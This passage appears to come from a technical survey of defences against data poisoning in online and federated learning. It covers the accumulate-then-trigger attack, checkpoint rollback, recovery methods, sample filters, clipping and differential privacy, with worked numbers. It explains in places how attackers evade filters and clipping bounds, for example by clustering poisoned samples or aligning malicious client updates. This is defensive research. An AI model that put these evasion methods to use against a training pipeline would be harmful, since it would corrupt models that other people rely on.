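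After 50 manipulated steps, a clean trigger batch did no visible harm, but a poisoned one already did a great deal. A probe with clean batches would therefore have passed a vulnerable model early in the attack, even if it had used the trigger batch itself. The operator could add harsher trial steps, for example by reversing the sign of a clean gradient, as the attacker does. Such a step may make any model worse, so the result is informative only when compared with earlier readings from the same model.

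Curvature is another candidate. The formula for the effect of a single step becomes more accurate with a second term:

validation loss after ≈ validation loss before − β (v · g) + ½ β² (gᵀHg)

H is the table of second derivatives of the validation loss, and gᵀHg measures how sharply the loss curves in the direction of the step. In the example with the loss 15w², both gradients are 30 and the second derivative is also 30. The first term lowers the loss by 90 and the second raises it by 135, so the loss goes from 15 to 60. For this loss, a step raises the loss whenever the second derivative exceeds 2/β, which is 20 at a learning rate β of 0.1.

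An operator can estimate curvature along chosen directions without writing out the whole table, which would be impossible to store for a large network. The operator could use this estimate to detect a model that is about to overshoot, but could still miss the attack, because the attacker's stated aim is to make v · g negative, and that term does not involve curvature at the final weights.

Pang and colleagues report neither kind of measurement, so their results don't show how well a probe would work. A simple experiment would be to save the model at several points in the accumulative phase and run the same probes on each copy. It should include an attacker who knows about the probes, since such an attacker could prepare the model to behave well on them. Zeno takes a sensible precaution against this by having the server draw its test samples only after the updates have arrived, so the attacker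 can't fit an update to them.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The obvious response to a sudden collapse is to roll back to a checkpoint, a stored copy of the weights. Restoring the latest checkpoint with good accuracy, though the natural choice, is likely to be a mistake after an accumulate-then-trigger attack. In the federated run, the model one step before the collapse looks fine but is already fragile. If the operator restores it and feeds it the same stream, the trigger batch will break it again.

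An operator who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps would have about ten from the accumulative phase, all with acceptable accuracy. The only clearly safe checkpoint is one saved before the attack began. Returning to it discards 1,000 steps of training, or 100,000 images at 100 per batch. If the attacker altered a tenth of those images, the operator can train on the other 90,000 again, provided there is a way to identify them.

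In online learning, the operator still has the batch that caused the collapse and can use it to find the right checkpoint. They can try the batch on a copy of each checkpoint, going backwards until it no longer does harm. If fragility grows with the number of manipulated steps, as it did in the runs with 50, 200 and 500 steps, they can use binary search instead, which covers about 1,000 checkpoints in ten trials.

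This gives only the latest possible date, which can't be assumed safe, because the model from the 50-step run would have passed such a trial with a clean trigger. It would be prudent to go back further than the trial suggests and to repeat the trial with harsher steps.

The trial is harder in federated learning because a client's update is a gradient computed at particular weights. Applying a stored update to an older model therefore doesn't show how that model would have responded. The clients would have to compute new updates from the old checkpoint.

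### Recovering a federated model

Choosing a checkpoint to roll back to requires some idea of when the attack began. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that a server usually does not know this, and that detectors need many updates to identify malicious clients with confidence. The safe option is to remove those clients and retrain from the beginning, but this makes every honest client repeat all its work.

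FedRecover also restarts from the beginning, but the server does most of the work. During normal training it stores every global model and every client update. During recovery it estimates what each remaining client would send:

estimated update = stored update + H (recovered weights − original weights)

In this formula, H approximates the second derivatives of that client's loss, so the last term corrects the stored update for the change in the model's weights. Estimation errors build up, so the server asks the clients for exact updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, and the last 5. Over 2,000 rounds, this schedule requires exact updates in 222 rounds, 89% fewer than if clients computed them every round. The server also asks for an exact update whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

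Cao and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 40 of 100 clients planting a backdoor. Recovery cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 1%, and the recovered model's error rate was 7%, the same as after full retraining. When the server replayed the honest clients' stored updates without the correction term, the resulting model was little better than guessing.

FedRecover also remained about as accurate as retraining when the detector missed up to half of the malicious clients. The exception was plain averaging, where it began to fall behind once the detector missed 40%. For comparison, Cao and colleagues repaired the poisoned model by training it further on clean data. This needed about 1,000 clean examples to do as well, and did much worse when the mix of classes in those examples differed from the original.

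The main drawback is the storage required. With 100 clients and 2,000 rounds, the server keeps 200,000 updates. For a network the size of ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, these updates would take up roughly 9 terabytes.

*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents Crab, a method that reduces how much the server must store and recompute. The server stores only the 60% of rounds in which the model changed most and, within those rounds, only the updates from the 70% of clients that agreed best with the combined update. Once the server knows which clients are malicious, it adds up how much they shifted the combined update in each stored round. It then restores the latest model for which this total is at most 30% of the honest clients' accumulated influence, rather than going back to the beginning.

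The tests used 20 clients and 40 rounds. When half of the clients planted a backdoor on MNIST, accuracy fell to 46.69%. Crab restored it to 88.11%, compared with 93.28% for full retraining. It usually rolled back to round 2 or 3 in such cases, and to rounds 5 to 7 when there were fewer attackers. Raising the limit from 10% to 30% lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, but at 90% the results became erratic and noticeably worse because the model it rolled back to already contained the backdoor.

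An accumulate-then-trigger attack could mislead this rule. Suppose that honest clients contribute an influence of 1 in every round, and that malicious clients join after a burn-in phase of 20,000 rounds and shift the update by 0.4 in each of the next 1,000. Their total influence is 400, well below the limit of 6,300 (30% of 21,000), so the rule would accept the latest model, which is the fragile one. Counting only recent rounds would make the rule stricter, but it would still measure how far the attackers moved the model, not how fragile they made it. Jiang and colleagues tested Crab, and Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover, against backdoors and the Trim attack, which tampers with the values in client updates. How either method would handle an accumulate-then-trigger attack is therefore an inference.

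Newer methods work similarly. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) divides training into windows and rebuilds a corrupted window from stored snapshots. It can't do this if the detector finds the malicious client in the first window, because there are no earlier values to refer to. If the attack has a long accumulative phase, the earlier windows used as a reference may also be corrupted by the time anyone notices it. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Unlearning with Certified Client Removal* (2024) adapts FedRecover's error correction to a setting where two servers compute jointly on encrypted data. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) describes recovery as unlearning, which means removing the detected clients' influence without full retraining.

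All of these methods need a list of malicious clients, which is hard to compile after an accumulate-then-trigger attack. With a clean trigger, the clients who took part in the damaging round are honest. An operator who investigates only that round would remove the wrong clients, and the recovery method would rebuild the model with the attackers' updates still included. The operator also has to investigate earlier rounds, in which accuracy showed no sign of trouble.

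## Filtering suspicious training samples

Recovery would be unnecessary if the operator could remove manipulated samples before the model trained on them. Sanitisation attempts this, usually by checking every sample against a rule. The operator trains only on samples that pass, and the set of all samples that would pass is called the feasible set.

Rejecting unusual samples should make it hard for an attacker to change the model, because the attacker can then add only ordinary ones. A federated server can't do this, because it doesn't see the training samples.

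### The sphere rule and the slab rule

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, study two simple rules for data with two classes. Each class has a centre, which is the average of its samples. Write x for a sample, c for the centre of the class its label names, and d for the centre of the other class. The rules are then

sphere rule: keep the sample if ‖x − c‖ ≤ r

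slab rule: keep the sample if |(x − c) · (c − d)| ≤ s

The sphere rule limits a sample's distance from its class centre in any direction. The slab rule limits that distance only along the line between the two class centres. The operator sets the limits, r for the sphere and s for the slab, so that the rules remove a chosen share of the data, for example 30%.

Suppose the positive class has its centre at (5, 1), the negative class has its centre at (1, 1), r is 4.5 and s is 8. Three samples labelled positive would fare as follows:

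| Sample | Distance from positive centre | Sphere rule | Slab score | Slab rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 1.4 | Keep | 4 | Keep |
| (5, 6) | 5 | Reject | 0 | Keep |
| (1, 1) | 4 | Keep | 16 | Reject |

The last sample lies exactly on the negative centre but has a positive label, so it could make the model much worse at telling the two classes apart. The sphere rule misses this sample, and the slab rule misses the second sample however far up it moves, so it makes sense to use both rules.

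### Certified limits on the damage

Tests against known attacks can't show how much damage a new attack might do, so Steinhardt and colleagues calculate a limit on that damage. Under certain conditions, the limit holds for every attack that adds a given share ε of poisoned samples.

Training looks for the model with the lowest total loss. Pick any model θ. The trained model's total loss can't be higher than θ's, or training would have chosen θ instead. Against a fixed θ, the attacker can do no better than to put every poisoned sample at the one accepted point where θ has its highest loss. Dividing by the number of clean samples gives

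loss after poisoning ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any accepted sample

If a model θ has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of 2 on the worst sample the filter accepts, an attacker who adds poisoned samples equal to 3% of the clean data can't push the loss above 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. A stricter filter lowers this limit by excluding the worst samples.

An algorithm finds the θ that gives the lowest limit by repeatedly selecting the worst accepted sample and adjusting the model to handle it. The selected samples form an actual attack, which can be used to check how close a real attacker could come to the limit.

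"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" tested linear classifiers behind a filter that combined both rules and knew the true class centres. On two image datasets, MNIST-1-7 (handwritten ones and sevens) and Dogfish (dogs and fish), no attack tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% poisoned data. The certified upper limits on test error were 7% and 10%. On the IMDB film-review dataset, adding only 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker has far more ways to change a sample without breaking either rule.

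The certificate depends on several conditions:

- The loss on the clean training data must be close to the loss on new data, which requires a large enough dataset.
- The filter must not remove clean samples that matter to the model.
- The loss must be convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys in which training can get stuck. This rules out neural networks such as ResNet-18.
- The full guarantee requires a filter that the attacker can't influence.

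The calculation also needs the clean data, so it is useful for comparing filters during design but not for certifying a live service.

The last condition matters in practice because an operator usually has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Suppose 100 clean samples average 0 on some feature. Adding three poisoned samples at 10 moves the average to 0.29, while adding 30 moves it to 2.3. When Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker shift the centres in this way, 30% poisoned data raised the error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. With up to 5% poisoned data, they could still certify both datasets as resilient.

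The operator of a continually trained model has to update the centres as customers' habits change, or the filter will start rejecting honest data. But updating them from the stream lets an attacker move them.

### When a filter stops an attack on a stream, and when it only slows it

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analyse filters for online learning in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*. They use logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, and update it on one example at a time. The attacker knows the filter and tries to move the model's weights to a chosen target by adding examples that pass the filter. The filter computes its class centres from clean data that the attacker can't alter.

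With labels y of +1 or −1 and learning rate η, one update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + η · yx / (1 + exp(y θₜ · x))

Every example therefore moves the weights in the direction yx, and never the opposite way.

Filtering can make an attack impossible. Suppose a model has a single weight of 0.5, the attacker wants to bring it to −0.5, and the filter accepts only examples for which yx is positive. Every accepted example then raises the weight, so the attacker can never reach the target. With many weights, the attack is also impossible if all accepted examples push the model to one side of a plane and the target lies on the other. A narrow enough slab rule can block a target in this way, although the attacker may find another harmful model in a direction the rule leaves open.

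A filter fails if it accepts short inputs that push the model straight towards the attacker's target. The simplest filter, which rejects any input with a norm above R, always accepts such inputs. Each poisoned example can then close at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to the target. If that fraction is 10%, 22 examples cover 90% of the original distance and 44 cover 99%. Lowering R makes each poisoned example less effective but also removes honest data.

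Between these cases are filters that accept the right direction but not the right lengths. Suppose the attacker wants to move a single weight from 0.5 to 1 with a learning rate of 1:

| Positive inputs the filter accepts | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|
| Any input up to 10 | 1 (an input of about 1.63) |
| Only 10 | At least 8 |
| Only 20 | At least 551 |
| Only 2.5 | Impossible |

Large inputs work slowly because the model already classifies them confidently and hardly adjusts to them. In the last row, reaching a weight of exactly 1 is impossible because one input of 2.5 takes the weight to 1.058 and further inputs only raise it, but 1.058 would be close enough for most attackers.

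The experiments covered tumour data with 9 features, film reviews with 100, and two image datasets with 784. In the first set, the attacker added between 80 and 200 examples at the end of the stream to try to reverse the model. The norm rule was the weakest defence. The slab rule resisted every attack over the widest range of thresholds, in some cases while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples.

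The second set poisoned 10% of the stream at random positions and measured mistakes on clean examples throughout. The slab rule was again the most effective on all four datasets. Error was usually lowest when the threshold kept 70% or 90% of the examples, so even a well-chosen filter discarded a noticeable amount of clean data.

The results also depended on the learning task. Clean examples quickly undid the damage on the tumour data, whereas on the film reviews, attacks against weak filters caused more mistakes than there were poisoned examples.

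Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri explain this difference with two artificial tasks, both protected by a norm limit of 1. In the first, inputs are either 1 or −1 and the label is the sign. An attacker who adds one example for every ten clean ones can't cause mistakes on more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 features and each clean example contains information about only one of them. The same attacker has a more than 99% chance of causing mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples.

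With 10,000 features, a poisoned input of norm 1 can have an entry of 0.01 for every feature, so at the start it pushes every weight by an amount proportional to 0.01. A clean example pushes one weight by an amount proportional to 1, which averages 0.0001 per weight. So one poisoned example counts for roughly as much as 100 clean ones.

These results favour the slab rule, but they concern linear models and attackers who want to cause many mistakes or produce a particular final model. The analysis doesn't cover accumulate-then-trigger attackers, who want a model that still works but breaks at the next step.

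### Coordinated samples that pass several filters

An attacker who knows about a filter can design poisoned samples to pass it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed attacks to pass five filters. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could enlarge the training set by at most 3%.

| Filter | What it removes | How the attack gets past it |
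|---|---|---|
| Distance to centre | Samples far from their class centre | Keep every sample within the limit |
| Slab | Samples far from their class centre along the line between centres | Keep every sample within the limit |
| Nearest neighbours | Samples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away | Place poisoned samples close together |
| Loss | Samples that a model trained on all the data fits badly | Place them together, so that fitting one fits them all |
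| Singular value decomposition | Samples outside the few directions that explain most of the variation | Place them together, so that they influence those directions |

The researchers prove that clustering the poisoned samples need not weaken the attack. For two common linear classifiers, if the accepted region for each class is fixed and convex (a straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it), copies of two distinct points, one per class, can do anything that a larger variety of poisoned points can. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

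With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a dataset of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. The filters removed more samples than the attacker had added, but not the poisoned ones.

In tests of one of the attacks, dropping the nearest-neighbour and singular-value filters would have made no difference. The slab rule helped most on images. On MNIST-1-7, 1% poisoned data raised the error to 4% without the rule, but even 3% poisoned data had no appreciable effect with it.

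The attacker in these tests had big advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test set. But Koh, Steinhardt and Liang found that none of the older attacks they tried could get past the filters. A filter's success against attacks that ignore it is therefore weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who plans around it.

Filters can also leave much of the damage from poisoning in place when the model is a neural network. In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) tested Sever, a filter that removes samples with unusual gradients. They poisoned a fixed set of MNIST digits and trained a small image network on it from scratch. Adding 3% poisoned data lowered accuracy by 9.55 points without Sever and 5.55 points with it. When they kept the poisoned images within the normal range of pixel values, accuracy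 fell by 5.87 points without Sever and 4.36 points with it.

### Four detectors tested against the accumulate-then-trigger attack

Pang and colleagues tested sample detectors against their own attack in the online setting on CIFAR-10. They chose four methods from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model, because their attack alters images with the same technique. All four methods compare an image's features, the internal values that a network computes from it, with stored features of training images that the model classified correctly.

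Kernel density measures how close a sample is to the stored ones. The similarity between two sets of features z₁ and z₂ is

K(z₁, z₂) = exp(−‖z₁ − z₂‖² / σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical features, 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. A sample with few close neighbours therefore gets a low density. Pang and colleagues stored 1,000 images per class and set σ to 0.01.

Local intrinsic dimensionality estimates how many directions the data spread out in around a sample. If rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest stored sample and the detector looks at k of them, then

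LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ)]

The result is about 3.3 for three neighbours at distances 5, 8 and 10, and about 19 for three at distances 9, 9.5 and 10. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, which suggests that the sample lies away from the normal data. The test used 600 neighbours out of 10,000 stored images.

The other two detectors model the features of normal images with Gaussian distributions, or bell curves in many dimensions, and calculate how likely a new sample is under them. Gaussian discriminant analysis assumes that all classes have the same spread. The Gaussian mixture model gives each class its own spread, so it can accept samples farther from the centre in a varied class than in a uniform one.

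Pang and colleagues plotted the four scores against the size of the changes to the images. Samples from the accumulative phase looked less anomalous than those from ordinary poisoning, and the researchers concluded that accumulative samples evade detectors more easily.

However, they give no detection rates or false positive rates, so the comparison is little help in judging whether a filter would work. Suppose clean images mostly score between 80 and 120, ordinary poisoned images score about 50, and the operator rejects everything below 80. The filter would remove most accumulative samples if they scored about 70, but miss most of them if they scored about 95. Both cases fit the published conclusion, because in both the accumulative samples look less anomalous than ordinary poisoned images.

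Pang and colleagues also don't report a run in which the operator removed the suspicious samples and continued training. We therefore don't know how much these filters would reduce the single-step drop, or how much they would lower accuracy when there is no attack.

### Small changes and a clean trigger

Even without those figures, there is good reason to expect a sample filter to struggle. The altered images keep their correct labels and look normal to a person. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so shifting every one by the limit of 16/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 3.5. If an image's pixels typically differ from the class average by 0.25, the image lies 13.9 from the class centre. Attacker changes unrelated to that difference would raise the distance to only 14.3. A sphere rule on raw pixels could hardly detect this, and a slab rule would probably do no better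 unless the changes happened to follow the line between class centres.

Filtering on the network's internal features is more promising than filtering on pixels, because a small change in pixels can cause a large change in features. But while an ordinary poisoner tries to do as much harm as possible with each batch, an accumulate-then-trigger attacker wants most of each manipulated gradient to match the clean one, to keep accuracy up. This probably also keeps the features fairly normal.

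A clean trigger batch gives a filter nothing to find, so the filter has to do its work during the accumulative phase.

A filter that removes most of the altered images might still not prevent most of the damage. Suppose an attacker alters 50 images in a batch of 100, and the filter removes 40 of them along with one clean image. The model then trains on 59 images, and 10 of them, about 17%, are altered. In Pang and colleagues' tests with an improving trigger batch, the single-step drop was 8.25 points when the attacker altered half of each batch and 5.49 points when they altered a fifth. Judging roughly from these figures, a filter that removes 80% of the altered images would prevent only about a third of the drop. If the attacker alters every image, the same filter leaves a batch of 20 altered images.

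The length of the accumulative phase may help the defender, though. Suppose a detector flags 5% of altered images and 1% of clean ones, too few to be of much use in judging a single image. Over ten fully altered batches of 100 images, it would flag about 50 images instead of 10. If the attacker altered only a tenth of each batch, it would flag about 140 images over 100 batches instead of 100. Chance alone typically shifts that count by about 10, so an operator who tracked the number of flags could notice the attack well before the end of a 1,000-step accumulative phase.

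No experiment described here tests this idea, and a change in the honest data could also raise the count. The idea also requires a detector that flags altered images more often than clean ones, which the published scores don't establish. Memorization Discrepancy, a later method designed for this attack, compares how the current model and an earlier one respond to the same sample, to get a stronger signal.

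## Limiting the size of updates with clipping and noise

A filter has to decide which samples look suspicious. Clipping avoids that decision by shortening every gradient or update whose norm exceeds a bound C and leaving the rest alone:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C / ‖g‖)

With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the gradient (−3, 4), which has norm 5, becomes (−0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays unchanged. Clipping takes almost no computation, so it suits streaming data. But it doesn't change a gradient's direction, so a small step that would have raised the loss still raises it after clipping, only by less.

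### Clipping the total or clipping each client

An operator can clip the gradient of a whole batch, or clip each example's gradient and then add up the results. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), a paper on privacy, defines both methods. Similarly, a federated server can clip the combined update or each client's update.

Whether the server clips the total or each client's update matters a great deal when one client is malicious. In the earlier example of the recovered offset, two honest clients send (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a malicious client sends (−4, 3) to bring the total to (−3, 4). If the server clips the total at 1, it gets (−0.6, 0.8), a short step whose direction the attacker fully chose. If the server clips each client at 1 first, the malicious update shrinks to (−0.8, 0.6) and the total becomes (0.2, 1.6), which mostly reflects the honest clients.

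### Why shorter steps help a fragile model

Take a model with a single weight w = 0.1 and a loss of 50w² on both the validation set and the next batch. The loss is 0.5 and the gradient is 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these results:

| Bound on the gradient | New weight | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | 40.5 |
| 5 | −0.4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The example illustrates fragility rather than the attack's own objective. As with the earlier loss of 15w², all the harm comes from overshooting, so a short enough step would lower the loss instead of raising it. If the batch gradient opposes the validation gradient, as the attacker intends, a tight bound can reduce the damage but can't make the step helpful.

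### Clipping against the accumulate-then-trigger attack

In their federated simulation on CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues clipped the combined gradient during the 1,000 accumulative steps and at the trigger batch. The table gives accuracy after the trigger batch for several bounds on the gradient's Euclidean norm. The ordinary attacker multiplies the loss on one poisoned batch by 20 or 50. The accumulative attacks use a clean trigger batch and differ in λ, the weight on making the model fragile.

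| Attack | No clipping | Bound 10 | Bound 1 | Bound 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, loss × 20 | 41.12% | 72.07% | 83.39% | 83.68% |
| Ordinary, loss × 50 | 10.18% | 72.07% | 83.14% | 83.66% |
| Accumulative, λ = 0.01 | 33.84% | 33.84% | 74.00% | 82.72% |
| Accumulative, λ = 0.02 | 21.73% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |
| Accumulative, λ = 0.05 | 12.64% | 25.42% | 63.47% | 78.98% |
| Accumulative, λ = 0.08 | 11.17% | 21.17% | 61.87% | 76.55% |

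Clipping easily stops ordinary poisoning because the attacker relies on large gradients. Multiplying the loss by 50 instead of 20 makes the gradient longer, but a clipping bound of 10 shortens it to the same length in both cases, and accuracy ends at 72.07% either way. With a bound of 1, the ordinary attack does no visible harm.

The accumulative attack needs much smaller gradients. At λ = 0.01, a bound of 10 made no difference, which suggests that no gradient in that run was longer than 10. The attack also left accuracy lower than ordinary poisoning did at every bound. But a bound of 0.1 (last column) kept accuracy between 76.55% and 82.72%, while the same attacks without clipping left it at 34% or less.

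These are accuracies after the trigger batch, not single-step drops. Except for the best-known run, which had 82.09% accuracy before the trigger, the table doesn't show how much accuracy the model had already lost during the accumulative phase.

Bounds on the maximum norm gave weaker protection. With a bound of 0.1, accuracy after the accumulative attack was 74.78% for λ = 0.02 and 64.31% for λ = 0.08. This bound still allows large gradients, since one with 11 million entries of 0.1 has a Euclidean norm of about 330. On MNIST, with the same bound and 200 accumulative steps, accuracy fell to 51.28%, compared with 98.28% after the strongest ordinary attack.

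A tight bound also slows honest training. If a typical gradient has norm 2, a bound of 0.1 shortens each step to a twentieth of its length. The operator can't compensate by raising the learning rate, because the step length is the learning rate times the clipped norm, so a higher rate would lengthen the attacker's steps by the same factor. Pang and colleagues plot the slower convergence, and the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also warns that overly strict thresholds hinder learning. Zhu, Guo and colleagues later used clipping as a baseline when they tested their own defence against the attack.

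### Many small steps can still add up

Many bounded steps can still add up to a large change. With learning rate β and bound C, one step moves the weights by at most βC, but T steps in the same direction can move them by TβC. If β and C are both 0.1, each step moves the weights by at most 0.01, and 1,000 steps can move them by 10 (ignoring momentum, which would increase this). If the steps pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel and move the weights by only about 0.3.

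At a bound of 10, the same 1,000 steps can cover a distance of 1,000. The attacker in the experiments had 1,000 steps at every bound, so at the tightest bound they could cover only a hundredth of that distance. Some of the protection in the last column may therefore be delay. An attacker with 10,000 or 100,000 steps might do much better, though a longer preparation also gives the operator more chances to notice the attack. Pang and colleagues don't report a run of that length.

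*XFED* (2026) describes PoisonedFL, an attack on federated learning in which fake clients keep their updates pointing in the same direction from round to round. Earlier attacks coordinated clients mainly within a round, so their effects partly cancelled out over time. The benchmark paper *SoK* (2025) also raises concerns about attacks that coordinate over many rounds to disrupt convergence.

The operator can't forbid updates that consistently move the model in one direction, because honest training also produces them. One alternative is to limit the weights themselves, as the federated defence CRFL does by clipping the combined model's weights and adding noise to them. This limits how far the weights can move in total, but a fragile model's weights may be no larger than a healthy one's, so it is hard to say whether CRFL would help against accumulate-then-trigger attacks.

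### Bounds on each client

Under a per-client bound η, M malicious clients can shift the total by at most Mη, and Pang and colleagues describe how an attacker could reach that limit. The attacker adds up the honest clients' clipped updates, subtracts the sum from the desired total, and has all M clients send the difference. If η is small, the server shortens each copy to η, but the copies all point the same way, so together they shift the total by Mη, compared with η for a single client.

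The paper supports this point only by argument. All its reported clipping results are for clipping the combined update, so we don't know how many clients the attack would need under a per-client bound. That number depends partly on how closely the honest clients' updates agree. Suppose 90 honest clients and 10 malicious ones each send an update of norm 1. If the honest updates all point the same way, their sum has norm 90 and easily outweighs the malicious updates. If they point in unrelated directions, their sum typically has a norm of only about 9.5, and the ten attackers can outweigh it by aligning their own updates, which then sum to norm 10.

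When the trigger batch is clean, a per-client bound also has to limit honest updates. If a server adds up 100 updates with a bound of 0.1 each, the total can reach 10, the bound used in the run that ended at 27.66%. If the server averages them instead, the combined update stays within 0.1.

The server also has to choose the bound. *FedGraM* describes per-client bounds as widely used in practice, with the server either fixing the value in advance or estimating it during training. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) uses the median norm of the current round's updates. If three honest updates have norms of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and two malicious ones have norms of 50, the median is 1.2, so a malicious minority can't push the bound above the honest range.

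A clipping bound set to the current round's median update norm could still fail against a clean trigger. If the model has become so steep that all the honest gradients grow at once, the median grows too and the server clips almost nothing. A bound based on norms from earlier rounds would avoid this, provided those rounds were normal. Centred clipping also uses earlier rounds, but it limits how far each update departs from the previous combined update.

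A bound on update size may do little by itself to stop a backdoor. In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a single malicious client scaled its update exactly to the bound, and its backdoor succeeded 90.49% of the time in one setting and 99.97% in another. One such client was enough at any bound that still allowed useful training. *SparseFed* (2021) points out that clipping can also make an attack harder to detect. An update of norm 50 stands out among updates of norm 1, but if the attacker clips it to 1, its size no longer distinguishes it.

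Clipping can still be useful as part of a defence. SparseFed's server applies only the largest entries of the combined update. In one set of tests, SparseFed completely stopped the backdoor attack when it also used a norm bound of 3, but didn't stop it at all without the bound.

*Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting with no server, where each participant trains its own model and combines it with its neighbours' updates. The defence sets one bound on the size of a participant's own updates and another on its neighbours', which lets the participant's own training count for more. Syros and colleagues report that this stopped their backdoors without lowering accuracy. They didn't test attacks on overall accuracy, such as the accumulate-then-trigger attack.

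### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was invented to protect personal data, but its guarantee also limits what a malicious client can do. It requires that the result of training depend very little on whether any one client took part. For any set E of possible models, adding one client may change the probability of ending in E only this much:

P(model in E, with the client) ≤ e^ε × P(model in E, without the client) + δ

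A smaller ε or δ means a stronger guarantee. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard method. In each round, the server clips every client's update to a bound S, sums the clipped updates, adds random noise in proportion to S, and divides by the number of clients. Clipping limits how much one client can contribute, and the noise makes a contribution of that size hard to distinguish from random variation.

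To apply this to poisoning, let E be the set of models with accuracy below 30%, and suppose honest training produces such a model with probability 0.1%. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, one malicious client can raise that probability to at most 0.27%. For a group of k clients, the exponent becomes kε, so the limit rises to about 15% for five malicious clients. For seven it exceeds 100% and therefore no longer provides any guarantee.

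Xie and colleagues prove robustness guarantees of this kind for a limited number of malicious clients, whatever those clients send. The guarantee should therefore cover an accumulate-then-trigger attack too, although their tests used backdoors, false labels and other kinds of model poisoning. The guarantee requires a server that clips and adds noise honestly, few malicious clients, and an ε that stays small throughout training. The last condition is hard to meet because each round a client joins uses up some of the privacy budget.

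Noise also reduces accuracy. Suppose the bound S is 1 and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each of ResNet-18's 11 million weights. The noise has a Euclidean norm of about 3,300. Dividing by the number of clients reduces this to 33 for 100 clients and 0.33 for 10,000, while the average honest update has a norm of at most 1. A phone service that samples thousands of clients per round may be able to tolerate this noise, but a dozen hospitals can't, although they are more exposed to a long accumulative phase.

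More noise doesn't always give a better guarantee. Xie and colleagues distinguish between limiting how well an attack can achieve its aim and certifying that the model's prediction on a given input will stay the same. Stronger privacy, which requires more noise, always tightened the limit on the attack. Certified predictions were best at a moderate level of privacy, probably because too much noise damages the model. The certificates for predictions tolerated fewer attackers when clients' data differed more.

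*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) similarly found that, in ordinary, centralised training, a small bound on each example's gradient increased the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed but didn't reduce the success rate, because many small gradients can add up to the same effect as one large one. Adding noise helped, but it significantly reduced accuracy. In the online version of the accumulate-then-trigger attack, the attacker may alter every image in the batch, so even if each image's gradient were bounded, there would be no clean majority to outweigh the altered images.

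### When clients add the noise themselves

Many systems use local differential privacy, in which clients add the noise themselves so that they don't have to trust the server with their raw updates. This is a much weaker defence against poisoning, because a malicious client can leave out the noise. In *PRECAD* (2021), servers can use cryptography to verify a bound on a client's whole update without seeing it, but malicious clients can still skip the clipping of individual records on their own devices.

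Attackers can do serious harm even when they clip and add noise as required. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested attacks on overall accuracy with 2 malicious clients out of 20. In one protocol, clients clip each example's gradient and add noise during local training. Malicious clients who did both but trained to increase the loss raised the error from 5.24% to 84.70% on MNIST, and from 36.75% to 60.57% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

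In a stronger version, the attackers also knew the number of clients. They estimated what honest clients would send and scaled their own uploads to cancel it, much like the recovered offset. The error on CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as random guessing. The protocol does not explicitly limit the size of the final upload, and enforcing a limit on the server would probably have weakened the attack considerably.

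The privacy settings in these tests were also too loose to guarantee much. ε was 13 on MNIST and 85 on CIFAR-10. The privacy bound scales with e^ε, and e¹³ is already about 440,000. The guarantee also covered individual examples rather than whole clients. Even with these loose settings, the CIFAR-10 model misclassified more than a third of the test images with no attacker present.

### Attacks hidden by privacy noise

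Noise can help an attacker by making malicious and honest updates look alike. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with backdoors. In the main tests, 30 of 120 clients took part in each round, 6 of them malicious. Honest clients clipped their gradients and added noise.

Malicious clients who skipped the noise had a strong effect, but some detectors easily found them. On MNIST, FLAME kept only 2% of their updates, and the backdoor succeeded about 11% of the time. Malicious clients who added noise like everyone else were harder to detect, but the noise weakened their backdoor.

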